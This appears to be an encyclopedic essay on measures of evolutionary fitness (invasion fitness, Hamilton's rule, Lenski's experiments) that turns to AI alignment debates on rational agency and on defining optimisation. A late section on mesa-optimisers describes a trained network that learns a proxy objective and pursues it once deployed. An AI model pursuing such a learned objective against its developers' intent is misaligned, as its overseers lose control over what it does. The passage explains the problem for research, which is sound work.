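| Newborns only | 0.67 | 1.22 | Late |
| All ages equally | 1.15 | 0.87 | Early |

When crowding kills newborns, the type with the most offspring over a lifetime prevails, but when it kills all ages equally, the type with the highest growth rate does. In *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, Smith, Doulcier and colleagues cite the general result that the right measure depends on the life stage at which crowding acts.

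They also compare the two measures in organisms that breed throughout their lives. An organism with birth rate b and death rate d has b/d offspring on average, and its line grows at a rate of b − d. If b is 0.2 and d is 0.1, it has 2 offspring on average and its line grows at a rate of 0.1. Doubling both rates leaves the lifetime total at 2 but doubles the growth rate, so after a storm has killed most of a population, the type with the doubled rates will refill the habitat sooner. Maturation time also affects the growth rate. In a model plant with the original birth and death rates, whose seeds take ten units of time on average to become adults and never die before then, the lifetime total is still 2 but the growth rate falls from 0.1 to about 0.04.

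### Good years and bad years

Suppose one type doubles in number in good years and shrinks to 0.6 of its number in bad years, and that good and bad years alternate. Another type multiplies by 1.2 every year. The variable type has the higher arithmetic mean growth factor, 1.3, but over each pair of years it multiplies by only 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, while the steady type multiplies by 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. The *geometric mean*, the constant yearly factor that would give the same long-run growth, correctly predicts which type grows more. It is √1.2, or about 1.095, for the variable type and 1.2 for the steady one. After twenty years the variable type has grown about sixfold and the steady type about 38-fold.

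The geometric mean is the right measure here because a bad year strikes every member of the type at once. If good and bad luck struck individuals independently, a large population of the variable type would grow by about 1.3 every year and would win. Gillespie derived a correction for each kind of luck, and Schreiber (2015) sets out both. For individual luck, as with the coin-tossing cows, one subtracts σ²/N from a type's average number of offspring, where σ² is the variance between individuals and N is the population size. When fortunes vary only between generations and the population is very large, selection favours the type with the higher value of

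μ − τ²/2,

where μ is the average number of offspring, which should be close to 1, and τ² is the variance between generations. A variance of 0.04 therefore costs a type 0.02 offspring if it comes from the weather. If it comes from individual luck in a population of 1,000, it costs only 0.00004. Shpak and Proulx (2007) explain that a large population gives no protection against conditions that affect every carrier of a genotype in the same way.

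The ranking of two types can therefore reverse as a population grows, as Shpak infers from Gillespie's formula in *Evolution of Variance in Offspring Number*. Suppose that type A averages 1.01 offspring with a variance of 3, and type B averages 1 with a variance of 1. In a population of 50, the formula gives 0.95 for A and 0.98 for B. In a population of 2,000, it gives 1.0085 for A and 0.9995 for B. The ranking reverses at a population of 200. Lehmann and Balloux (2007), in *Natural Selection on Fecundity Variance in Subdivided Populations*, suspect that biologists largely ignored this effect because they assumed that natural populations are large. But a large species may consist of many small groups, which is the case they analysed.

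Some organisms give up part of their average success to reduce the risk of disaster, which biologists call *bet hedging*. Smith and colleagues modelled an annual plant that can leave some of its seeds dormant in the soil. Each year has a one-in-twenty chance of drought, and plants that germinate in a drought produce no seed. If all the seeds germinate every year, the first drought wipes out the line, and there is a 64 per cent chance of at least one drought in twenty years. The long-run growth rate of a newly arrived type was highest when about 80 per cent of its seeds germinated each year. Its chance of lasting twenty generations was highest when considerably fewer germinated, because more dormancy meant smaller fluctuations in its numbers. The model deliberately used small populations, of about 25 to 80 adults, which exaggerates the difference. Even so, the two measures favour different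 germination rates for the same plants in the same climate, which is a problem for anyone who wants a single measure of fitness.

### Invasion fitness

The types already in a habitat largely determine how well a new one does. Metz, Nisbet and Geritz (1992), in *How Should We Define ‘Fitness’ for General Ecological Scenarios?*, took this into account by defining fitness as the long-run growth rate of a rare type in the environment that the residents create. If N(t) is the number of organisms of the rare type Y at time t, and X is the resident type, then

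s_X(Y) = lim (T→∞) (1/T)·[ln N(T) − ln N(0)].

The calculation treats Y as too rare to affect the environment. Biologists now call s_X(Y) *invasion fitness*. Y tends to spread if it is positive and disappears if it is negative. A resident type whose numbers show no long-term trend has an invasion fitness of zero in its own environment. The definition covers crowding, changing weather and organisms of different ages. In a variable environment without crowding, it reduces to the logarithm of the geometric mean.

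Suppose that two types of organism, X and Y, live for one year and eat the same food. When F units of food are available, each X leaves 4F/(F + 30) offspring and each Y leaves 2F/(F + 8). In an empty habitat with 30 units of food, X leaves 2 offspring and Y about 1.6, so X grows faster. As X fills the habitat, it eats the food down to 10 units, where each X leaves exactly one offspring. A rare Y then leaves about 1.11, so s_X(Y) is ln 1.11, or about 0.1, and Y spreads. Once Y has taken over, only 8 units of food remain, and X cannot return because it would leave only about 0.84 offspring. Metz and colleagues derive the general rule that a mutant able to persist on less food can always invade a stable population limited by a single food.

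Under this definition, an evolutionarily stable strategy is a type in whose environment every alternative has negative invasion fitness. As Metz and colleagues point out, the definition does not imply that evolution maximises fitness in general, because each successful mutant changes the environment that determines the next mutant's fitness.

Comparing the invasion fitnesses of two types does not always identify one as fitter. In the contest between hawks and doves, each type can invade a population of the other, and in the stable mixture both have a long-run growth rate of zero. Metz and colleagues show that evolution can lead a population of one type to a point where it splits into two types that can each invade the other.

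Luck causes a different difficulty, because the mutation that would spread fastest is not always the one most likely to survive. A mutation with a small advantage s has about a 2s/σ² chance of surviving its early generations, where σ² is again the variance in offspring number. Haldane's figure of 2k applies when the variance is 1. Suppose one mutation has a 4 per cent advantage and a variance of 1, and another has a 6 per cent advantage and a variance of 3. The second spreads faster if it survives, but its chance of surviving is only 4 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the first. According to Smith and colleagues, the chance of survival matters more for long-term evolution when useful mutations are rare and spread one at a time. Speed becomes more important when many of them compete at once in organisms that rarely recombine their genes.

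Smith and colleagues propose a further measure for types that coexist, like hawks and doves. One introduces a single hawk into a population of doves, adds up the number of hawks alive in every generation until they die out, and averages the total over many trials. One then compares this average with the average for a single dove introduced among hawks. Suppose that a hawk's line becomes established in 20 per cent of trials and then lasts 1,000 generations with an average of 40 members. A dove's line becomes established in 10 per cent of trials, but then lasts 4,000 generations with an average of 50 members. If lines that fail count as zero, the averages are 8,000 for hawks and 20,000 for doves. Hawks become established more often, but by this measure doves are 2.5 times as fit.

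Specialists have largely accepted that they must choose between measures of fitness. Benton and Grant (2000) compared the common measures in *Evolutionary fitness in ecology* and found each appropriate only in some circumstances. In the lecture slides *How should we define fitness for general ecological scenarios?*, Metz asked for a definition that would predict both how a single gene spreads and the direction of long-term evolution, and warned, "We will have to make compromises!"

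### Inclusive fitness

All the measures so far count only an organism's own descendants. Hamilton's 1964 papers changed this, because an allele can also spread by making its carriers help relatives who have copies of it. John Maynard Smith, reviewing Dawkins's book in the London Review of Books, explains that ordinary fitness could wrongly predict gene frequencies in such cases.

Hamilton's definition has two steps. One starts with the number of offspring that an individual raises, and removes the effects of everything its neighbours do to help or harm it. One then adds the effects of the individual's own behaviour on its neighbours' reproduction, multiplying each by the relatedness, r, between them. Relatedness is roughly the share of their genes that two individuals have in common through recent ancestors. It is ½ for full siblings, ¼ for half-siblings and ⅛ for first cousins. If helping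 costs the helper c offspring and gives the relative b more, selection favours helping when

rb > c.

Under *Hamilton's rule*, selection favours helping a relative when rb is greater than c, where r is their relatedness, b is the number of extra offspring the relative raises, and c is the number the helper gives up. Suppose that each of two full sister birds would raise two chicks alone. If one raises only one chick in order to help the other, who then raises five, c is 1 and b is 3. Because r is 0.5 for full sisters, rb is 1.5 and selection favours the help. Between first cousins, rb would be only 0.375, so it would not.

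A common mistake is to add up all the relatives' offspring instead of only the extra ones:

| | Chicks raised | Inclusive fitness | Mistaken total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | 1 | 1 + ½ × 3 = 2.5 | 1 + ½ × 5 = 3.5 |
| Sister | 5 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 + ½ × 1 = 5.5 |

The mistaken total includes two chicks that the helper's sister would have raised anyway, and counts the three extra chicks for both birds. It also rises with the number of relatives a bird has, even if she doesn't help them. A bird with ten sisters, each raising two chicks unaided, would score 2 + ½ × 20 = 12. Alan Grafen warned against this error in 1982 in *How not to measure inclusive fitness*.

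The correct sum is harder to measure, because a field biologist has to estimate how many chicks the sister would have raised alone. Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions argued in 2019 against subtracting the help received. Their "folk definition" would give the sister a score of 5, and the three extra chicks would then appear in both scores. This double counting does not matter when one compares the choices open to a single bird, since the help she receives is the same whatever she does, but it means one cannot add up such scores across a population.

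Dawkins's fifth sense, personal fitness, gives the same answer as Hamilton's rule in this case without weighting by relatedness. Suppose the allele for helping is rare, and a carrier is equally likely to be the bird who can give help or the one who needs it. If she can give help, she does so and loses one chick. If she needs help, there is a probability of ½ that her sister also carries the allele and helps her, which gains her three chicks. A carrier therefore raises 2 − ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ × 3 = 2.25 chicks on average, compared with 2 for other birds, and the allele spreads.

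### The dispute over Hamilton's rule

In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson attacked inclusive fitness theory in *The evolution of eusociality*, published in *Nature*. Eusocial animals, such as ants and honeybees, live in colonies in which most members do not breed. Nowak and his colleagues argued that the theory works only under narrow assumptions, for example that the effects of different individuals' actions simply add up. They thought ordinary models of selection were simpler and covered more cases, and that close relatedness was a consequence of eusociality rather than its cause.

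Patrick Abbot and more than a hundred other biologists replied in the same journal in 2011 that the theory is as general as natural selection and has an excellent record of prediction. Sex ratios provide some of the best evidence. In ants, males develop from unfertilised eggs, so a worker's relatedness is ¾ to her full sisters but only ¼ to her brothers. If the queen has mated once and the workers control how the colony raises its young, they should invest three times as much in females as in males. Biologists have found female-biased investment in many such species. These successes show that relatedness matters, but Hamilton's rule could still have exceptions.

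Van Veelen (2018) argues in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* that whether the rule can fail depends on how b and c are defined. If they are defined by comparison with what would have happened had an individual not helped, the rule has exceptions. Suppose relatives interact in pairs. A helper loses one offspring and its partner gains one, but if both help, each gains two more. With r = ½, rb is 0.5 and c is 1, so under the rule helping should not spread. Yet when helpers are rare, half of them have partners who also help, and a helper's average gain is −1 + ½ × (1 + 2) = +0.5. Non-helpers almost never meet a helper and gain about nothing, so helping spreads.

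Alternatively, one can define b and c statistically, as the coefficients of the formula that best predicts an organism's offspring from its own behaviour and its partner's. The rule then never fails, but the coefficients change as helping becomes more common:

| Share of helpers | Cost, c | Benefit, b | rb − c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0.5 |
| Half | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Almost all | −0.33 | 2.33 | 1.5 |

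Helping has the same consequences in every row, but its "cost" falls and then becomes negative. This version of the rule always gives the correct direction of selection, as the defenders say, but the critics are also right that, like the Price equation, it only describes an outcome biologists must already have measured.

van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton’s rule*, adds further terms to the rule for effects that do not simply add up. In the example, let q be the probability that a helper's partner also helps. Helping then spreads when −1 + ½ × 1 + 2q > 0. The three numbers that describe the interaction stay the same while q rises with the share of helpers. The review that *eLife* published with the final version of van Veelen's paper summarises his point as being that there is no reason to insist on a rule with only b and c. If effects do add up, the extra terms vanish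 and Hamilton's version is enough.

In a statement from the University of Amsterdam, *The science of sacrifice* (2025), van Veelen says that his result "doesn't just close the debate" but also provides a more powerful framework. The more restrained assessment in *eLife* calls the analysis convincing and valuable but "not entirely new". The paper explains much of why both sides could think they had proved their case about the rule. It cannot settle how often the effects of helping are not additive in real animals, or whether close relatedness was necessary for the first ant colonies to evolve.

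### Measuring fitness in the laboratory

In 1988 the microbiologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* from nearly identical ancestors. Every day the experimenters move 1 per cent of each population into fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply about a hundredfold before the glucose runs out. The experimenters keep live samples of earlier generations in a freezer, so they can make evolved bacteria compete with their ancestors. They mix the two, count them, let them grow for a day and count them again. A genetic marker with almost no effect on growth makes the colonies of one type red and those of the other white.

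The experimenters define relative fitness as the ratio of the two growth rates,

w = ln(E₁/E₀) / ln(A₁/A₀),

where E and A are the numbers of evolved and ancestral bacteria at the start (0) and end (1) of the day. If the evolved type multiplies 120-fold and the ancestor 80-fold, w is 4.79/4.38, or 1.09. By 50,000 generations, the average was about 1.7.

Even this careful measurement depends on the formula used. In the example, the evolved bacteria have a growth rate 9 per cent higher than their ancestors', but they leave 50 per cent more descendants per day, which is an advantage of about 6 per cent per generation, since there are about 6.6 generations in a day. The result also depends on how much the bacteria are diluted each day. If each day's growth were tenfold instead of a hundredfold, and the two types multiplied 12-fold and 8-fold, the evolved type would still leave 50 per cent more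 descendants per day, but w would be 1.20 instead of 1.09. Anyone who compares fitness values from different laboratories therefore needs to know which formula and which dilution they used.

The measurement combines everything that affects a day's competition, including how soon the bacteria start growing after a transfer, how fast they divide and how well they survive when the glucose runs out. It does not show how much each of these contributes, or how the bacteria would do on another sugar or outside the laboratory. It can also mislead when a type's success depends on how common it is. In one of Lenski's populations, two types have coexisted for thousands of generations because each has an advantage when it is rare. A single competition started with equal numbers of each might show one type winning, even though neither can eliminate the other.

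Field biologists can rarely run such competitions. On the Scottish island of Rum, they have instead followed individual red deer since the 1970s and counted each one's calves to measure its classical fitness. A lifetime total leaves out when the calves were born, and counting a stag's calves requires genetic tests of paternity.

### One concept or several

Most of these conflicts disappear once one specifies the circumstances. A biologist will predict the wrong winner if she compares lifetime totals when crowding kills all ages equally, or uses the arithmetic mean when a drought strikes every plant at once. In both cases she is using the wrong measure of fitness rather than a different concept of it. This supports the view that there is one central concept, the tendency of a heritable type to become more common through selection, and that biologists need different measures of it in different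 conditions. *Concepts of fitness and selection* reaches a similar conclusion about four definitions, including inclusive fitness, arguing that some lead to equivalent versions of evolutionary theory and the rest to versions that are logically very close.

Two of Dawkins's senses do not fit this view, however. The number of calves one deer raises is the result of a single life, luck included, so it can only be evidence about the deer's type. Spencer's sense concerns how well an organism's body suits its surroundings, which helps explain why a type spreads but is not its tendency to spread. Confusing these two senses with the central one led to Galton's mistake and to much of the argument about tautology.

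Fitness also has components that cannot always be combined into one number. A type can usually die out but spread quickly when it survives, or it can start poorly but last a long time. Even complete knowledge of the circumstances does not determine which of these matters more. Smith and colleagues say they disagree among themselves about whether fitness is a real property that all the measures capture imperfectly or only a summary of births, deaths and growth, though their models are the same on either view.

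Dawkins thought Hamilton should have abandoned the word "fitness" and asked only which genes leave more copies. Biologists would then not have had to divide credit for the same chicks between two sisters. But they would still have had to decide when to count the copies, and whether a gene that spreads fast but often dies out does better than one that spreads slowly and lasts.

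## Whether rationality is more like fitness or like momentum: a debate in AI alignment

Population geneticists can calculate how a type will spread even though biologists still disagree about what fitness is. Some AI alignment researchers hope for a comparable theory of *agents*, systems that choose actions in pursuit of goals. In their field, called *agent foundations*, they study how an agent should form beliefs and make decisions when it has limited computing power and is part of the world it reasons about. They hope the answers will help make powerful AI systems safe. *My research agenda in agent foundations* compares the missing theory to Newton's *Principia*, which let people answer questions about how physical objects move. Much of the early work in agent foundations took place at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California.

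### Ngo's comparison

In his 2018 essay *Realism about rationality*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo doubted that such a theory exists. He compared momentum with evolutionary fitness. At everyday speeds, any object's momentum is its mass times its velocity, wherever it is, but no biologist can write down a simple equation for a wolf's fitness in terms of more basic traits. Ngo argued that more research would not change this, because the calculation would require a description of the wolf's whole body, genes and surroundings.

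He expected intelligence to resemble fitness more than momentum, and called the opposite view "realism about rationality". He thought this realism makes several other ideas seem natural, such as that there is an ideal decision theory, or that contradictory preferences are a serious fault even when they do no harm. He doubted it mainly because human and animal intelligence is messy, and so are neural networks. He granted that people can solve many problems their ancestors never met, which might suggest a simple principle behind intelligence. But an animal can also thrive in a new habitat, and that doesn't make its fitness easy to formalise.

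### Demski's and Filan's replies

Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, agreed that rationality is probably more like fitness than like momentum, but did not think this counted against studying it. He argued that a biologist who notices similarities across many animals should want a theory of evolution to explain them, even if the theory depends on a concept as awkward as fitness. Demski thought Ngo should have contrasted momentum with something like the bystander effect, the finding that people are less likely to help a stranger when others are present. Population geneticists at least have exact equations for simplified populations, and he expected theories of agency to be similarly exact about simplified cases.

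Daniel Filan, an AI researcher who had been an intern at MIRI, asked why anyone was treating evolution as informal. He cited the Price equation and described evolution as a mathematical theory with some inputs, such as fitness, that are hard to specify. Haldane's equations of 1924 fit that description better, since biologists can use them to forecast allele frequencies once they have the fitnesses, whereas they can use the Price equation only to divide up a change they have already measured. Filan hoped for a theory of rationality about as neat as electromagnetism, which also needs inputs, in its case the measured properties of materials.

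Existing theories of ideal agents have a similar gap. AIXI is a mathematical description of an agent that has unlimited computing power and considers every program that might be producing its observations. It gives a program k bits long an initial weight of 2^−k, so it favours simple explanations. But a program's length depends on the programming language. If the same explanation takes 100 bits in one language and 120 in another, its weight differs by a factor of about a million. Filan found this troubling, while Demski was more willing to accept that a theory of rationality would be partly subjective.

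Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, added that scientists build successful mathematical models on vague concepts such as "atom" and "demand", and that even momentum is not well defined in every curved spacetime. She hoped for something like computational complexity theory. A programmer who knows that a problem is exponentially hard should expect to solve only small or special cases, even if the theory doesn't provide the best way to solve them.

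### How far an imprecise theory reaches

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, shared Ngo's doubts. He agreed that the mathematical theory of natural selection, together with genetics, had been very influential in biology and medicine. But he thought the general insight, that a process of small improvements shaped each part of an organism for reproduction, would have had little influence if nobody had developed the mathematics. Ben Pace disagreed, arguing that the insight deserved much of the credit because the mathematics could not have existed without it.

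Shah argued more broadly that an imprecise theory supports only conclusions close to it. From the theory of evolution, one can infer that overusing antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria, but he doubted that one could go much further. A programmer, by contrast, can write "x + y" without thinking about the circuits that do the addition, because they almost never fail. Engineers can therefore put many levels of design on top of one another. Shah thought advanced AI was at least two levels away from MIRI's theories, which would first have to change how people do machine learning.

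If each step in a ten-step chain works 90 per cent of the time and failures are independent, the whole chain works only 35 per cent of the time. If each step works 99.9 per cent of the time, the chain works 99 per cent of the time. Filan replied that designers can allow for faults at lower levels. If three components that each work 90 per cent of the time perform each step and the majority decides, each step works 97.2 per cent of the time and the whole chain 75 per cent. This redundancy helps when parts fail at random, but not when the theory behind all three components is wrong.

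Demski gave kin selection, the theory behind Hamilton's rule, as an example of a theory built on fitness. It supports his argument fairly well, because the prediction that worker ants should invest more in females was reached through several steps of reasoning and was still right about the direction, even though the exact ratio is less certain.

Antibiotics also show that rough numbers can be enough to choose a treatment. Suppose an infection contains 100 million bacteria, and one in ten million resists each of two drugs through independent mutations. About ten bacteria will resist each drug, but the chance that any resists both is about one in a million. If resistance to each drug were ten times as common, that chance would still be about one in ten thousand. A doctor could therefore choose to combine the drugs without knowing the mutation rates precisely.

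Demski thought AI safety might work like computer security, where experts do not need an exact model of every attacker. They look for an argument that depends on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true. Shah replied that the assumptions would have to be about the AI system people actually build, and that an imprecise theory of rationality would give little reason to be confident in them.

### Perfect fitness and perfect rationality

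Ngo later decided that his objection was about limiting cases. In a reply to Demski, which by 2020 he considered a better summary of his view than the essay, he accepted that fitness is a sound concept but denied that "perfect fitness" makes sense. Einstein had learned a great deal by imagining extreme speeds, but Ngo doubted that anyone would have discovered evolution by imagining organisms that live forever or have infinitely many offspring. He did acknowledge that Malthus had done something similar with populations. He suspected that perfect rationality is as incoherent as perfect fitness, and thought MIRI was mostly studying intelligence in the limit of perfect rationality.

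The biology supports him on fitness. Invasion fitness depends on which types are already present, so neither hawks nor doves are fittest in general. But biologists routinely use other idealised limits. The Hardy–Weinberg proportions, for example, assume an infinite population, which introduces little error when the real one is large. Biologists can calculate how far a real population departs from that limit, but nobody can yet calculate how far a real AI system departs from an ideally rational one.

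Demski replied that agent foundations inherited the ideal of perfect rationality from decision theory and mostly tries to make it more realistic. One example is *logical induction*, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that an agent has not had time to prove. It describes how those probabilities should improve as the agent keeps calculating, although the method needs enormous computing power. Ngo answered that this approach would make little progress if the ideal it starts from is incoherent.

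Demski still considered the ideal a useful starting point, since people can handle many gambles by choosing the highest expected value, though he acknowledged that this does not always serve them well. Suppose a gambler has a 60 per cent chance of winning each bet, and winning doubles her stake. Staking everything ten times gives the highest expected wealth, 6.2 times her starting money, but she has a 99.4 per cent chance of losing it all. Staking a fifth of her money each time gives the fastest long-run growth, about 2 per cent per bet. Biologists face the same choice between arithmetic and geometric means when good and bad years alternate. In both cases the mathematics is exact once someone decides what to maximise and over what period.

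### Three questions in one

Much of the disagreement came from treating three questions as one:

| Question | For natural selection | For rational agency |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone calculate the central quantity from basic traits? | Seldom. Biologists usually measure fitness after the event. | Not in general. Developers mostly test what an AI system can do. |
| Can anyone calculate what follows once the quantity is known? | Yes, for simplified populations. | Yes, for idealised agents with given beliefs and goals. |
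| Does a practical aim require either calculation? | It depends on the aim. | This is the main point in dispute. |

Ngo's essay was about calculating fitness from an organism's traits, while Filan's reply was about how a population changes once its fitnesses are known, so both could be right. Haldane calculated the strength of selection on the peppered moth from dates and frequencies, without an equation connecting wing colour to survival. Physics has the same division. Newton's second law gives the motion of a falling leaf once the forces on it are known, but nobody can write those forces down simply.

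Similarly, an AI researcher can hold that agency is a natural concept and still doubt the usual equations for it. A commenter on *Agency is not a natural kind* argues that evolution makes agency a rather natural concept, but that treating an agent as maximising a single measure of value is a drastic simplification. In the commenter's view, real organisms are loose bundles of evolved and learned rules of thumb.

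Demski and Shah disagreed mainly about how useful the research was. Demski eventually said they probably differed about how "real" rationality is, but he doubted this mattered much to their disagreement about research.

### Testing the counterfactual

Between 1859 and 1918 biologists had Darwin's insight without the mathematics of Mendelian populations, so this period is a partial test of Shah's claim. The insight did influence biology. It led Bates to his account of mimicry and Weldon to measure thousands of crabs, and Darwin used it to work out how an orchid and an unknown moth could have shaped each other. But Shah was closer to right on whether biologists would accept selection as the main cause of evolution. They had largely lost confidence in it by 1907, and Fisher, Haldane and Wright did much to restore that confidence. Much of the *Origin*'s influence in the meantime came from common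 descent, which would be true whatever caused species to change.

The test has several flaws. Biologists before 1900 lacked equations, but they also lacked a correct theory of heredity, which came from Mendel's experiments. They also believed Kelvin's low estimates of the Earth's age, which physicists gave up after the discovery of radioactivity. Some mathematics already existed, such as Müller's calculation for butterflies and Düsing's for the sex ratio. Shah also imagined that the mathematics never arrived, whereas it arrived after 59 years. The period is almost useless for judging his claim about medicine, because antibiotics came into wide use only in the 1940s.

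Anyone who cites only Darwin in favour of informal concepts has also picked a case that turned out well, and one success cannot show how often informal theories succeed. Orthogenesis, one of natural selection's rivals around 1900, was informal too, and it guided research for decades before biologists abandoned it.

Alignment researchers also have a different purpose from biologists, who wanted to explain organisms that already existed and could wait for better theories. They want to make AI systems safe before someone builds dangerous ones. Demski thought engineers might well produce highly capable AI "blindly", through computing power and trial and error, but would need better understanding to be confident that it was safe. Breeding is a rough parallel. As Shah noted, farmers improved crops and livestock long before anyone understood evolution. But selection can have effects that nobody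 predicted, such as the changed fertility of Mather and Harrison's flies. A breeder can discard such a line and start again, which might not be possible with a dangerous AI system.

Shah accepted that theory becomes more valuable if people must get everything right the first time, but this did not convince him that MIRI had the right strategy. He and Demski both doubted that a theory of rationality would arrive soon enough to affect real systems. Demski was even more pessimistic about doing without one, so he worked on it anyway.

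### Formal and informal work in 2025 and 2026

The argument has since moved towards the role of experiments. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) describes his work as not quite mathematics and not quite science, because he wants to understand real agents but works almost entirely by thinking and proving theorems. He could not think of an experiment that would help. Powerful agents do not exist yet and would be too dangerous to build as a test, and he doesn't think current AI models display what he wants to understand. He believes researchers already have enough information about agents and only need to understand it. He compares this to computer science, where people worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer.

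An anonymous critic replied that experiments are how scientists find out whether a model describes anything real. The critic wrote that most elegant mathematics never finds a practical use, and that people remember only the exceptions. The critic also argued that humans and current AI models can both be studied, and that a theory of agency that applied to neither would probably not apply to the first powerful AI systems. Another commenter answered that most experiments are forgotten too, and that Einstein's thought experiments and Turing's theory of computation had been worth many failures. Altair said he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality and intends to test his theory, but after a little over three years of work he did not yet have one that made strong enough claims to test.

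The history of population genetics partly supports each side. Fisher and Wright found the factor-of-two error in the theory of drift by comparing derivations, without an experiment. But Pearson's 1904 calculation was mathematically correct and still rested on a wrong assumption, which Yule could identify partly because biologists had measured how closely relatives resemble one another. Agent foundations has few measurements of that sort, though Cole Wyeth, another researcher in the discussion, offered one. He had predicted that language models without special training would come fairly close to the kind of ideal prediction that AIXI uses, and he reported an experiment in which they did, though he called the connection very loose.

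In the same discussion, Ngo wrote that he had changed his mind dramatically and now held something close to the realism he had criticised in 2018. He thought people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform* (2026), he takes seriously the idea that "deep, principled theories of intelligence" are waiting to be discovered. He also believes that the principles of agency are the same at every scale, so evidence about economies and societies can improve technical work on alignment. This view still leaves a large role for observation, but it differs from his earlier proposal to learn mainly from how existing intelligence works. His change of mind shows that he no longer finds his own comparison with fitness persuasive, though it is not evidence that the theories exist.

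Some researchers now hope to combine formal and experimental work in one organisation. In June 2026 a group that included members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team launched Resolution, first called Sequent, to seek higher confidence in alignment methods than current work provides. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Resolution's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, describes the organisation's subject as the alignment of superintelligence. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026) invites applications from theorists who accept the need to move quickly and from experimenters who want more rigour. The organisation also plans to automate much of the research. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, the new members say they hope AI will speed up their work, though it isn't clear how much it will help. Before joining, they also worried that automated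 research might make AI more capable and so leave less time to finish the theory.

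## Attempts to define optimisation in AI alignment

Alignment researchers often describe a dangerous AI system as a powerful optimiser, but they have not agreed on how to define the term. Filan (2018), in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, gave a practical reason to want a definition. A developer might train a neural network to choose actions that earn a high reward, without realising that the network searches for actions that score well by some other standard. The two standards might agree throughout training and diverge once people use the network. With a good definition, the developer could check for this kind of search before running the network.

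### Improbably good outcomes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had proposed a measure ten years earlier. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from an agent's ranking of all possible outcomes. Let f be the fraction of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that occurred. The optimisation power, in bits, is then

log₂(1/f).

Suppose someone wants ten books in alphabetical order. There are 3,628,800 possible orders and only one is perfect, so a perfect shelf represents 21.8 bits of optimisation. If we rank the orders by how many pairs of books are the wrong way round, a shelf with one such pair is among the ten best, which gives 18.5 bits.

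The measure does not include effort, so a person who shuffled the books millions of times until they were in order would score the same 21.8 bits as one who sorted them in a minute. The score depends on how likely each outcome would be without optimisation. For the organ that needs a particular allele at each of 100 loci, a set of genes that contains them all represents 664 bits if each of those alleles has a frequency of 1 per cent, but 100 bits if each locus has two alleles, counted as equally likely.

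The measure also requires knowing what the agent wants, since some mind might prefer any given outcome. Yudkowsky's answer is to assume an optimiser only when describing its aims and power shortens the whole description of events. We need not attribute a desire for heads to a coin that always lands heads, because "it always lands heads" is a shorter description. A commenter pointed out that if every optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance alone produces an outcome that good only once in 1,024 times.

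Filan's examples challenge any definition of optimisation that compares what happens with what would have happened without the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle far more reliably than no cap would, but it is only a rigid object that someone designed for the purpose. Filan credits Demski with this example and accepts that Yudkowsky can exclude the cap because it has a simpler description. Filan's second example, his liver, is harder to exclude because it is complicated. Without it he could not earn money, so his bank balance is much higher than it would otherwise be, yet it seems wrong to say that the liver optimises his bank balance. One commenter suggested that the liver affects income only through health, and so is better described as optimising health. The commenter saw that some rule would be needed to stop the same reasoning from continuing down to the liver's exact chemical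 effects.

### Search inside the system

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser by its internal workings, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. This definition excludes a bottle cap, which does not search for anything, but includes a program that compares possible plans using such an objective.

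Training a neural network is a search, because the training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's numerical weights to improve its score on a *base objective*. If the resulting network also runs a search, Hubinger and colleagues call it a *mesa-optimiser*, and they call the objective of that search the *mesa-objective*. Programmers choose the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever happened to produce good results in training.

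*Risks from Learned Optimization* gives the example of a program trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in these mazes, so the program might learn either objective. If it learned the second, it might skilfully head for the wrong things in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. The *inner alignment problem* is making the program's learned objective (the mesa-objective) match the objective used to train it (the base objective). *Outer alignment* means choosing a base objective that matches what the programmers want.

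Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, replied that this definition covers only one of two kinds of optimisation. In *selection*, a process tries out many options, evaluates each and keeps the best, as a training algorithm does. In *control*, a system gets one attempt and has to steer as it goes. A heat-seeking missile can follow only one path, so measuring its optimisation power requires choosing other paths to compare it with. Demski thought guided missiles probably steer by formula rather than by search, and a plant pursues complicated ends without representing a target anywhere. Neither would be an optimiser under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, although such a system might still do serious harm. Hubinger and colleagues themselves wrote that it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have coherent aims.

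Demski could not draw an exact line between selection and control. A chess program plays each game once, as in control, but chooses its moves by search, as in selection. A gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds can try any of them at any time, as in selection, but every trial costs money, so Demski classed this as control. Natural selection involves trials of many variants, but each trial is an organism's actual life, as in control. He considered whether selection and control might be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system, and ended by saying he was probably still confused.

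### Convergence on a target

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an *optimising system* as a whole physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting states, its *basin of attraction*, to a much smaller set of target states, despite disturbances along the way. The definition does not single out a part of the system that does the optimising.

Flint's first example is a computer program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly adjusts x to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it can still arrive at 1.41421. This doesn't work for every number, although Flint wrote that it does. With his program, a guess of −1 leads to minus the square root of two, and a guess of 23 produces larger and larger numbers. The program is an optimising system, but one has to work out its basin of attraction.

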